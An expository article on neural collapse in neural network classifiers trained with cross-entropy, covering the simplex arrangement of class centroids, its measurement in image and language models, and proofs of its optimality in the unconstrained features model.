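# Neural collapse in classifiers trained with cross-entropy: the simplex of class centroids and when training fails to reach it

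## Features, centroids and the four properties of neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in the last layers of neural network classifiers when training continues long after the network classifies every training example correctly. The network maps all training examples of one class to almost the same point in its last hidden layer, and the points for the different classes form a regular simplex, which is two opposite points for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three and a regular tetrahedron for four. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured this pattern in standard image classifiers and named it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Later work has proved the simplex optimal in some simplified models, and has also found settings where another arrangement is better or where training does not reach the best one.

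### The classifier and its loss

A classifier takes an input x, for instance an image, and picks one of K classes. A neural network does this through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and, except in the final layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate. Everything before the final layer amounts to one function h, which turns x into a list of d numbers h(x), the activations of the last hidden (or penultimate) layer. This vector is the feature of x. The final layer has a weight matrix W, with one row wₖ per class, and a bias vector b. It computes

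z = Wh(x) + b.

The coordinate zₖ = wₖ·h(x) + bₖ is the logit of class k, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin of an example is the logit of its correct class minus the largest other logit, so a positive margin means a correct prediction.

Counting wrong answers gives a quantity that jumps, and gradient-based training needs one that varies smoothly. The usual choice starts from the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss of an example of class k is then −ln pₖ, or equivalently

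loss = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−(zₖ − zⱼ))), with the sum over all classes j other than k.

Every term in the sum is positive, so the loss never reaches zero, however large the margin. Take three classes and an example of class 1 with logits (2, 0, 0). The answer is already correct. Multiplying W and b by a common factor changes no decision on any input, but it does change the loss:

| Factor on W and b | Logits | Probability of class 1 | Loss |
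|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.240 |
| 2 | (4, 0, 0) | 0.965 | 0.036 |
| 5 | (10, 0, 0) | 0.99991 | 0.00009 |

No scaling factor minimizes the loss. *On the Emergence of Simplex Symmetry in the Final and Penultimate Layers* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) states the general version. If a family of classifiers allows free rescaling and contains one member that gets every example right, the cross-entropy loss has no minimizer in that family. The loss only approaches zero as the scale goes to infinity.

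In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained a network without any penalty on its weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The training error was 0% after both 2,000 and 4,000 passes through the data. Between those two points, the training loss fell from 10⁻⁴ to 3·10⁻⁵, while the norm of the last layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) rose from 25.9 to 27.54. This stage of training, when the error is zero and the loss is still falling, is called the terminal phase.

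An optimal arrangement therefore exists only if the norms are bounded or penalized in the loss. Alternatively, one can ignore length and study direction. For a linear classifier on fixed, linearly separable inputs, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent makes the weights grow like log t, where t is training time, while their direction converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin for a given norm. For almost every dataset, the remaining gap in direction shrinks only like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t, so the geometry can keep changing long after the loss looks negligible.

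### Centroids and the simplex

Suppose the training set has n examples of each of K classes, and let hₖᵢ be the feature of example i in class k. The class centroid is the mean feature of the class, μₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ hₖᵢ. The global mean is the mean of the centroids, m = (1/K) Σₖ μₖ. (With unequal classes, this differs from the mean over all examples, which gives larger classes more weight.) The centred centroids μₖ − m sum to zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions.

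Centring can greatly change the angles between centroids. The centroids (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles, so their pairwise cosines are 0. Subtracting their mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), changes the pairwise cosines to −1/2, the same as between vectors from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its vertices.

A simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF, is a set of K vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosines all equal −1/(K−1). "Equiangular" refers to the equal angles. "Tight frame" means that the vectors cover every direction of the space they span equally. Papyan and colleagues define the standard version by the columns of the matrix

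M = √(K/(K−1)) · (I − (1/K) 11ᵀ),

where I is the K × K identity matrix and 1 is the column of K ones. Column k is the k-th coordinate axis minus the average of all K axes, stretched back to length one. The formula thus repeats the centring of the example above, for any K. Rotating the whole figure, rescaling it or placing it in a space with more dimensions gives another simplex ETF. The matrix has K rows, but the figure itself needs only K − 1 dimensions, which allows shorter coordinates:

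| K | Unit vectors | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and −1 on a line | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2) | −1/2 | 120° |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1)/√3, (1, −1, −1)/√3, (−1, 1, −1)/√3, (−1, −1, 1)/√3 | −1/3 | 109.5° |

No K vectors can all be further apart in angle than those of a simplex, where every pair has cosine −1/(K−1). The squared length of the sum of K unit vectors equals K plus the cosines of all K(K−1) ordered pairs. It cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(K−1), and the closest pair has a cosine at least as large as the average. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) cites this limit as Rankin's simplex bound, its name in coding theory.

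The angle between class centroids falls toward 90° as the number of classes grows. It is 96.4° for ten classes and 90.06° for a thousand, where a simplex is hard to distinguish from a set of perpendicular vectors. The difference is large with two, three or four classes.

### NC1 to NC4

Papyan and colleagues describe neural collapse as four properties that the network approaches as training goes on. C denotes the matrix whose columns are the centred centroids μₖ − m.

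- NC1, within-class collapse: every feature converges to the centroid of its class. In symbols, the within-class covariance S, the average of (hₖᵢ − μₖ)(hₖᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ over all training examples, goes to 0.
- NC2, simplex centroids: the centred centroids converge to a simplex ETF. The differences between the lengths ‖μₖ − m‖ go to 0, and the cosine between μₖ − m and μⱼ − m goes to −1/(K−1) for every pair of different classes.
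- NC3, alignment of the classifier: each row wₖ of the final layer comes to point along the centred centroid of its own class, with one common scale factor. In symbols, Wᵀ/‖W‖ − C/‖C‖ goes to 0.
- NC4, nearest-centroid decisions: the class with the largest logit wₖ·h + bₖ comes to be the class whose centroid lies nearest to h, the one with the smallest ‖h − μₖ‖.

In practice, S has to be compared with the spread between classes, because halving every feature divides S by four without changing the geometry. Kothapalli (2022), in the review *Neural Collapse*, gives the usual measure, trace(SB⁺)/K. Here B is the between-class covariance, the average of (μₖ − m)(μₖ − m)ᵀ, and B⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which inverts B on the directions in which the centroids differ. The measure is small when the spread within classes is small relative to the spread between them.

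NC1 can hold without NC2. Each class may sit on a single point while the points form a lopsided figure, or while two of them coincide. NC4, by contrast, follows from NC2 and NC3 together with one condition on the bias. Expanding the squared distance from a feature to a centroid gives

‖h − μₖ‖² = ‖h − m‖² − 2(μₖ − m)·(h − m) + ‖μₖ − m‖².

The term ‖h − m‖² is the same for every class, and under NC2 so is ‖μₖ − m‖². The nearest centroid is therefore the one with the largest (μₖ − m)·(h − m). Under NC3 that product is proportional to wₖ·(h − m), which equals the logit of class k if bₖ = −wₖ·m. With this bias, which cancels the global mean, choosing the nearest centroid is the same as choosing the largest logit. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, track this cancellation by measuring the norm of Wm + b during training.

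### Units, penalties and paths

Many networks end their last hidden layer with the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. All features, and therefore all centroids, then have non-negative coordinates, so the mean m of the centroids cannot be zero unless every feature is zero. The vectors of a simplex around the origin sum to zero, so these centroids cannot form one before centring.

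ReLU can also stop weights from training. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For a weight feeding a ReLU unit, this slope contains the slope of the ReLU as a factor, which is 0 on negative inputs. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a study of network pruning, defines a dead unit as one that comes to output zero on the entire training set and stays that way. The gradient of the loss is then zero for the unit's incoming weights, and also for its outgoing weights, because their gradient is proportional to the unit's output. A unit can also be dead for a single class. Examples of that class then do not affect its incoming weights, though examples of other classes may still change them and, by chance, revive the unit. If every unit in the last hidden layer is dead for one class, the centroid of that class is the zero vector.

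Weight decay is the standard penalty on norms. In its original form each update first shrinks all weights by a small fraction and then takes the gradient step:

new θ = (1 − λ)θ − α∇L(θ).

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the training loss, α for the step size and λ for the decay rate. The other form adds a term (λ′/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. The gradient of this term is λ′θ, so in a step of size α it subtracts αλ′θ from the weights, and the two forms coincide when λ′ = λ/α. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) points out that this equivalence holds for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, but not for Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately.

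Proofs about training often replace the discrete steps with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the differential equation θ′(t) = −∇L(θ(t)). The loss then falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so the weights can stop only where the gradient is zero. Some of these points are strict saddles rather than minima, meaning that the loss curves downward in at least one direction, as x² − y² does along the y axis at the origin. A small random push is usually enough to leave a strict saddle, but a local minimum that is not the best one has no downhill direction.

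### The unconstrained features model

A full network is very hard to analyse because its many nonlinear layers interact. Mixon and colleagues proposed a simpler unconstrained features model, which drops the input and all layers before the last. It treats the feature of each training example as a vector of free variables, which the optimizer adjusts together with W and b. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 512-dimensional features, the model has 25.6 million free variables in place of the weights of the earlier layers.

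Mixon and colleagues used the squared error as their loss. The version with cross-entropy that Zhu and colleagues study is to minimize

(1/(Kn)) Σₖ Σᵢ CE(Whₖᵢ + b, k) + (λ₁/2)‖W‖² + (λ₂/2)‖H‖² + (λ₃/2)‖b‖²

over W, b and the matrix H of all features, where CE(z, k) is the cross-entropy loss of logits z for an example of class k. Both W and H need a penalty. Halving W and doubling H leaves every product Whₖᵢ unchanged, so with a penalty on W alone the features could grow without limit and carry the loss toward zero. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, impose caps instead, one on the average squared norm of the rows of W and one on that of the features. For a network with ReLU features, the natural variant adds the constraint that no entry of H is negative.

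The argument for the model is that modern networks often have far more weights than training examples. Such a network can fit almost any outputs on those examples, so its features on the training set can take almost any values. Weight decay in the earlier layers acts like the penalty on H because it limits how large the features can get when the inputs are bounded, as Zhu and colleagues note. But the model has no test examples, so it cannot explain accuracy on new data. It also fails for networks too shallow to set their features independently. E and Wojtowytsch give the example of three inputs on a line, where the middle one belongs to a different class from the outer two. A network with a single hidden layer cannot choose its outputs at the three points separately, because its first layer is linear along the line.

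The arrangement of centroids with the lowest penalized loss depends on the loss, the penalties and the constraints on the features. Whether training reaches it also depends on the starting weights and the optimizer. In 2020, E and Wojtowytsch listed as unknown whether the simplex would still form with ReLU activations, classes of very different sizes, or training with Adam. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports collapse under Adam but none under AdamW, which differs from Adam only in how it applies weight decay. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that the simplex need not be the global optimum in deep networks with weight decay.

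## Image classifiers measured after zero training error

Papyan and colleagues found neural collapse by training 480 image classifiers far beyond the point where they fit their training images and measuring the features during training. They used three families of network: VGG, a plain stack of layers; ResNet, which adds shortcuts around groups of layers; and DenseNet, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones. Their seven datasets ranged in difficulty from MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) to ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The other five were Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and STL-10 (photographs in ten classes).

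### Training recipe and measurements

Papyan and colleagues used the same number of training images for every class, cutting ImageNet to 600 per class. They used no data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes), so the images were identical in every epoch, or pass through the data. Training lasted 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet, and used weight decay and SGD with momentum, which adds a fading average of earlier steps to each new one. For each pair of network and dataset, they tried 25 step sizes (10 on ImageNet) and kept the model with the best test accuracy in the last epoch. They took the terminal phase to begin at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabelled images can keep a network from reaching 100%.

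They tracked the following quantities, all of which are zero under perfect collapse:

| Property | Quantity |
|---|---|
| NC1 | trace(SB⁺)/K, on training images |
| NC2, equal lengths | standard deviation of the lengths ‖μₖ − m‖, divided by their mean |
| NC2, equal angles | standard deviation of the cosines between centred centroids |
| NC2, widest angles | average distance of those cosines from −1/(K−1) |
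| NC3 | squared distance between Wᵀ/‖W‖ and C/‖C‖ |
| NC4 | share of test images for which the network's choice differs from the nearest training centroid |

All of these fell during training, and the within-class spread kept shrinking well into the terminal phase. The dataset strongly affected how far it fell. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, read the NC1 curves as reaching about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST but staying above 1 in the hardest ImageNet case.

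At an NC1 value of 1, images of one class scatter about as widely in a typical direction as the class centroids do. A network in that state has not reached NC1, but it can still have near-zero training error on ImageNet because the 1,000 centroids differ in up to 999 directions. If the centroids form a simplex and the two spreads are equal in every direction, any two centroids are about 45 within-class standard deviations apart, measured along the line joining them.

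Listing NC3 and NC4 in separate rows overstates how much independent evidence they add. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the features sit exactly on the vertices of a simplex, the largest-margin linear classifier has both properties. Gradient descent on fixed features tends toward that classifier anyway.

### What the measurements leave out

The NC2 and NC3 measurements all use centred centroids, and centring alone produces part of the simplex pattern. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that centred centroids of equal length always have an average cosine of exactly −1/(K−1). Centred centroids sum to zero, which gives vectors of equal length their lowest possible average cosine.

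Four centroids can have the same average cosine as the corners of a regular tetrahedron, −1/3, without forming a simplex. If they lie at the corners of a square, each has cosines of 0, 0 and −1 with the other three, which also average −1/3. Abrahao withdrew simplex claims from an earlier version of the same work for this reason. The objection does not apply to the results of Papyan and colleagues, because they measured how much the cosines vary from pair to pair. The standard deviation is 0.47 for the square and 0 for a regular tetrahedron.

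Centring also removes the centroids' position relative to the origin, so adding the same vector to every centroid changes none of the NC2 measurements. The centroids (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form an equilateral triangle, and so do (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Both sets are possible with ReLU features and both get a perfect NC2 score, although the second has a class centroid at the origin. With two classes, any two distinct centroids pass the test because centring makes them exact opposites. To distinguish such arrangements, one must measure the centroids' lengths and angles before centring or check which units are active for each class.

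In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) counted active units in fully connected ReLU networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units each, trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, NC1 fell from 48 at the start of training to 0.0013, and their measure of distance from a simplex fell from 1.27 to 0.19. By then, on average, 56% of the units in the last hidden layer were dead for a given class, and all but one of the 4,096 were dead for some classes and active for others. On the three ten-class datasets, the average share of dead units per class was 24% to 29%. Collapsed classes in these networks thus differ partly in which units are active, which the centred measurements do not show.

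The NC1 measure excludes within-class variance in every direction along which the class centroids do not differ. With ten classes and 512 feature dimensions, it covers at most 9 of those dimensions.

### Structure inside a collapsed class

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, asked whether the small variation that remains within a class is just noise. They paired the ten CIFAR-10 classes without regard to meaning, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the five merged labels. NC1 and NC2, computed for five classes, fell as they do in ordinary training.

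Even so, each merged class contained two visible clusters of features, one for each original class. The features had grouped by the ten original classes earlier in training, and the collapse into five groups came after training accuracy had reached 100%. To test how much of the original labelling survived, Yang and colleagues went through four steps:

1. They projected the features of each merged class onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together but does not preserve distances.
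2. They split each projection into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, without using the original labels.
3. They trained a linear classifier on the original, unprojected features, with the ten clusters as labels.
4. They tested this classifier on the CIFAR-10 test set, matching clusters to class names in whichever way gave the best score.

The accuracy was above 93%, about the same as for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The procedure was given the number of clusters per merged class and the best matching of names to clusters, but not which image belongs to which cluster.

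This result is consistent with NC1, which concerns only the size of the variation. If every feature moved a thousand times closer to its centroid, the NC1 measure would fall by a factor of a million, but a linear classifier with weights a thousand times larger could separate the two clusters as well as before. So "features collapse to a point" accurately describes distances at the scale relevant to the network's final layer, but the features still retain more than the label. The unconstrained features model has no inputs, so it cannot produce such clusters from the data.

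The clusters remained after 1,000 epochs. They appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and some combinations of step size and weight decay made them clearer than others. They were also less distinct when the original classes were similar. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, which put related classes together, bicycles and motorcycles mixed, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from them. When each group instead contained five random classes, the classes within it separated much better.

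### Training images and test images

Papyan and colleagues measured only NC4 on test images, and NC4 is agreement between two decision rules, which can both be wrong. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) examined whether the features of new images also collapse in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They defined weak test collapse, where the features of every new image land on one of K points, and strong test collapse, where they land on the point for the image's correct class. Both definitions let training time go to infinity while the number of training examples stays fixed.

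The strong form cannot be achieved in practice because it would require even a network trained on ten images to classify perfectly. A rough calculation shows the effect of ordinary errors. If a ten-class network classifies 89% of test images correctly, spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, and maps every test image exactly to a vertex of the simplex, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance on the test set is still about 0.3. The weak form allows such mistakes, but it requires the network to map a continuous range of images onto K separate points.

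Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG models on five of the same datasets for 80,000 SGD steps. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the variance ratio fell toward zero on the training set but levelled off on the test set, under both definitions. They did not find test collapse in any of their settings. The ratio did not always become negligible even on training images, for instance with VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

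They also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. More images gave less spread on the test set but more on the training set. The increase on the training set may disappear with longer training, since these runs stopped at a fixed loss of 10⁻⁶. The decrease on the test set agrees with a theorem in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025), which limits the gap between within-class variance on the training set and in the whole population to order 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the class.

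Hui and colleagues note that one can construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training set and guesses at random on everything else, so collapse on the training set alone does not guarantee accuracy on new data. However, *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that for certain well-separated data, a three-layer network can reach both NC1 and vanishing test error.

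Papyan and colleagues had suggested a closer link, because test accuracy rose between the first epoch at zero training error and the last in 18 of their 21 pairs of network and dataset. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points. But on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet. Their schedule cut the step size tenfold twice during training, so the gains may have causes other than collapse.

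Collapse can be a disadvantage on new tasks. Hui and colleagues trained a network to tell animals from objects in CIFAR-10 and then retrained it to recognize eight individual classes. The more the features had collapsed in the first stage, the lower the accuracy after the second. This is consistent with the clusters that Yang and colleagues recovered, because a group such as "animals" contains related classes, and those were the ones that mixed in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

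Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found a similar drawback when they compared the layers of one VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more collapsed a layer was, the less useful its features were for new datasets (correlation −0.60), but the better they were for detecting unfamiliar images (0.77). Layers also differ in other ways, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of collapse.

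### Larger networks and ordinary training

As of late 2026, the evidence for strong collapse comes mainly from classifiers trained for hundreds of epochs on small, balanced image datasets. Outside those conditions, most measurements show partial collapse or none.

For ImageNet, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues report that the typical distance of a feature from its class centroid is 0.33 times the length of the centroid. For a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST with the same settings, the ratio is 0.00075. The ImageNet figure may understate the spread, because the distance is divided by the length of the uncentred centroid, which includes whatever all classes have in common. The rows of the ImageNet classifier have nearly equal lengths but unequal angles, so the simplex does not form either. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task and to two common practices, data augmentation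 and early stopping. The original experiments by Papyan and colleagues used neither practice and still gave high values on ImageNet, which suggests that difficulty is at least part of the cause.

Training length matters in smaller applications too. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and the language model BERT on two text classification datasets. Neither model showed strong signs of collapse within the usual number of training steps, and the NC1 values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

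Transformers can come close to collapse on an easy task. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) describes a small vision transformer trained on MNIST, first with cross-entropy and then with squared error. Its NC1 value levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021 and did not fall below 0.01 in 800 epochs. The architecture may not have caused the plateau, because the model was trained with AdamW, and *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* found no collapse with that optimizer.

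Language models are also classifiers, with one class for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list how these models violate the usual conditions for collapse. Tokens outnumber feature dimensions, so a full simplex does not fit. Some tokens are far more common than others, and training normally ends after a few epochs. The same text can also be followed by different tokens, and because identical inputs have identical features, those features cannot sit on two tokens' centroids at once.

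Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on children's stories and found that within-class variability fell as the models grew and trained for longer. Abrahao found no consistent trend with size in 14 public models. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance lay within token classes, and in the other, 69% did. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Wu and Papyan divided the variance by the fourth power of the distance between centroids rather than the square, so doubling every feature cuts their measure to a quarter even though the geometry stays the same. Abrahao had seen a similar measure produce a false trend with model size, and switched to shares of total variance, which do not depend on the scale of the features.

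## Features free to move anywhere: the simplex is optimal

In the unconstrained features model with equal class sizes, cross-entropy is lowest when all examples of a class share a single point and the points for the different classes form a simplex. The examples of a class coincide because the loss is convex, and a limit on length then determines the positions of the classes.

### Merging a class into one point

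Jensen's inequality says that the value of a convex function at the average of some points is at most the average of its values at those points. E and Wojtowytsch apply this to the loss of an example of class k as a function of its logits:

Φₖ(z) = ln(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − zₖ.

The function is convex if it never curves downward. Along a direction a, its second derivative is

Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ)²,

where the pⱼ are the softmax probabilities. This is the variance of a number that takes the value aⱼ with probability pⱼ, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if all the aⱼ are equal. Moving in that direction adds the same constant to every logit, which changes no probability.

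Suppose two examples of class 1 have logits (2, −2, 0) and (2, 0, −2). Each has a loss of 0.143. Their average, (2, −1, −1), has a loss of 0.095, a third less.

Because logits are a linear function of the feature plus a bias, the average logits of a class are the logits of its centroid. Moving every feature of a class to the centroid therefore cannot raise the loss, whatever W and b are. It also shortens the features on average:

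(1/n) Σᵢ ‖hₖᵢ‖² = ‖μₖ‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ‖hₖᵢ − μₖ‖².

The second fact matters because W maps some directions to zero when there are more feature dimensions than classes. Within-class spread in those directions leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged but increases the features' average squared length. A penalty on squared length therefore makes full within-class collapse (NC1) strictly better than any spread.

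### Placing the classes

With one point per class, the loss still has no minimum unless something limits the scale. E and Wojtowytsch first limit the logits directly, requiring each example's logit vector to have length at most R. We can then minimize the loss for each class separately, because the logits for one class do not restrict those for another.

The gradient of Φₖ is p − eₖ, where eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The gradient's coordinates sum to zero, and it never vanishes because pₖ is always below 1. Any minimizer z must therefore have length exactly R, and the gradient at z must be parallel to z, so the coordinates of z also sum to zero. The loss is strictly convex among vectors whose coordinates sum to zero, so there is only one minimizer.

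Swapping the logits of two wrong classes changes neither the loss nor the length. Since the minimizer is unique, the swap must leave it unchanged, so all its wrong logits are equal. Write α for the correct logit and β for each wrong one. Then

α + (K−1)β = 0 and α² + (K−1)β² = R²,

which gives α = R√((K−1)/K) and β = −R/√(K(K−1)). The cosine between the logit vectors of any two classes is −1/(K−1), so they form a simplex.

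With three classes and R = √6, the solution for class 1 is (2, −1, −1). Other logit vectors of the same length do worse:

| Logits for an example of class 1 | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, −1) | 3.00 | 0.095 |
| (2.45, 0, 0) | 2.45 | 0.159 |
| (1.73, 0, −1.73) | 1.73 | 0.189 |

*The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (Beggas, 2026) gives a shorter proof that the simplex is optimal. If the logits sum to zero and the correct logit is fixed, Jensen's inequality shows that the loss is lowest when the wrong logits are all equal. For K classes and a logit vector of length R, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then caps the correct logit at R√((K−1)/K). Beggas also notes that a vanishing loss does not imply a simplex. As t grows, the loss goes to zero for the logits t·(2, 0, −2) as well as for the simplex logits t·(2, −1, −1), although the simplex gives the lowest loss at any given length.

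Class sizes don't affect this argument, since they only multiply terms that the proof minimizes separately. E and Wojtowytsch expect class sizes to matter once the outputs for different classes depend on each other.

### From logits to features

A simplex of logits does not guarantee a simplex of features. In an example from Beggas, stretching all features along one axis, shrinking them along another and making the opposite changes to the classifier weights W leaves every logit the same. With three classes and a factor of 2 on each axis, two of the features end up 3.5 times as long as the third.

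E and Wojtowytsch rule this out by dropping the bias and requiring that no feature be longer than R and that W not lengthen any vector. The logits then have length at most R, so the simplex found above is the best possible result. To reach it, every feature must have length exactly R and W must preserve that length.

If a matrix W lengthens no vector and preserves the length of h, then WᵀWh = h. For two such features h and g, this gives Wh·Wg = h·g. So W also preserves the angles between features, and the features form a rotated copy of the logit simplex.

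This last step requires the Euclidean norm, although the logit result holds for many other norms. E and Wojtowytsch justify using the Euclidean norm for the final layer by noting that Gaussian initial weights and gradient descent are both compatible with Euclidean geometry.

Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, limit each vector separately. They take one example per class, drop the bias, and give every feature uₖ and every classifier row wₖ length 1. The classes now interact, because wⱼ contributes to the loss of every example and not only those of class j. Lu and Steinerberger apply Jensen's inequality twice, first across the wrong logits of each example and then across classes. This reduces the problem to maximizing

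K Σₖ wₖ·uₖ − (Σₖ wₖ)·(Σₖ uₖ).

The expression is large when each row points along its own feature and the vectors cancel out in the sum. Its maximum is K². Reaching that maximum with equality in both uses of Jensen's inequality requires the features to form a simplex and each row to equal its feature. The second use averages over classes with equal weights, so the balance between classes matters here.

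The table gives the losses for three classes when each row equals its feature:

| Arrangement of the three unit features | Loss of classes 1, 2, 3 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex: 0°, 120°, 240° in a plane | 0.369, 0.369, 0.369 | 0.369 |
| 0°, 90°, 180° in a plane | 0.408, 0.551, 0.408 | 0.456 |
| Three perpendicular axes | 0.551, 0.551, 0.551 | 0.551 |
| Classes 1 and 2 together, class 3 opposite | 0.759, 0.759, 0.240 | 0.586 |

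In the last arrangement, class 3 has a lower loss than in the simplex, but the higher losses of classes 1 and 2 outweigh this. The losses here are high because unit length limits the margin to 1.5. Longer rows lower the loss, and the simplex remains optimal whatever their common length.

### Penalties instead of limits

Training normally penalizes weights instead of imposing hard limits. Zhu and colleagues study the penalized objective introduced earlier, where λ₁ sets the penalty on W and λ₂ the penalty on the features. For equal classes and d ≥ K, they prove that every global minimum has the following form:

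- The rows wₖ form a simplex around the origin.
- Every feature of class k equals √(λ₁/(λ₂n)) · wₖ.
- All entries of the bias are equal, so the bias does not affect the probabilities.

ReLU features, which are never negative, cannot take this form.

The only thing left to determine is the size of the simplex. Inserting this form into the objective leaves one unknown, the margin M:

ln(1 + (K−1)e^(−M)) + (K−1)√(λ₁λ₂n) · M.

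At the minimum, the total probability of the wrong classes equals (K−1)√(λ₁λ₂n). With three classes, 100 examples per class and λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.0005, this is 0.01, so the network assigns the correct class a probability of 99% and the margin is 5.29. Stronger penalties shrink the simplex, and once √(λ₁λ₂n) reaches 1/K, all features and rows are zero at the minimum.

Penalties also rule out the stretched features in Beggas's example. With one feature per class and equal penalties, the cost for each class is proportional to

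½(‖wₖ‖² + ‖hₖ‖²) = wₖ·hₖ + ½‖wₖ − hₖ‖².

Stretching leaves the correct logit, wₖ·hₖ, unchanged, so the penalty is lowest when each row equals its feature. In the example with a factor of 2, stretching more than doubles the total penalty.

### Why the penalized model has no traps

Gradient descent may not find the global minimum even when we know what it is. For d > K, Zhu and colleagues prove that every other point with zero gradient is a strict saddle, so the model has no local minimum worse than the global one.

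Suppose three classes have one example each, and classes 1 and 2 start with the same feature and the same row. Their features then have equal gradients, as do their rows, so gradient flow never separates the two classes. The flow can approach a point where the gradient is zero and the two classes still coincide.

A second-order change does separate them. Suppose h₁ and w₁ move a small distance ε along a direction orthogonal to every row and feature, and h₂ and w₂ move the same distance the opposite way. For both examples, the correct logit rises by ε² and the logit of the other class in the pair falls by ε². To second order, the mean loss falls by (2/3)ε² while the penalties add (λ₁ + λ₂)ε². With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.0005, the decrease in loss is more than 600 times the increase in the penalties.

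The general proof also relies on an unused feature direction, which is why it assumes d > K. It rewrites the problem in terms of the product WH. The loss is convex in this product, and so is the smallest weight-decay penalty among all pairs W and H that give it. Every local minimum of a convex problem is global, and this remains true for the original problem in W and H when there is a spare direction. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that d = K is enough.

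Zhu and colleagues use earlier theorems about strict saddles to conclude that gradient descent from random starting values reaches a global minimum, which is a simplex, with probability one. Some starting values lead to a saddle instead, but their total probability is zero. The result does not limit how long convergence takes, and a run can stay near a saddle for a long time. It also applies only to free features, not to the weights of a network that computes them.

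### Gradient flow without a penalty

*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (Ji et al., 2021) removes the penalties and the bias. The loss then has no minimum, and W and H grow without limit. Gradient flow's tendency toward large margins, which Soudry and colleagues had proved for linear classifiers on fixed inputs, replaces the penalties.

Ji and colleagues first show how large the smallest margin in the training set can be for given norms:

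smallest margin ≤ (‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(K−1)√n).

Only neural collapse with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖ reaches this bound. Equivalently, it has the smallest total squared norm of any configuration that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

The convergence theorem assumes that the loss, summed over all examples, falls below ln 2 at some time during training. Every example is then classified correctly, since a misclassified example alone adds at least ln 2 to the loss. The theorem describes the direction of (W, H), which is the pair divided by its total norm. Any direction that training approaches again and again must satisfy the first-order conditions for the minimum-norm problem, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The best solution must satisfy these conditions, but other arrangements can too, so the theorem does not prove that training reaches the simplex.

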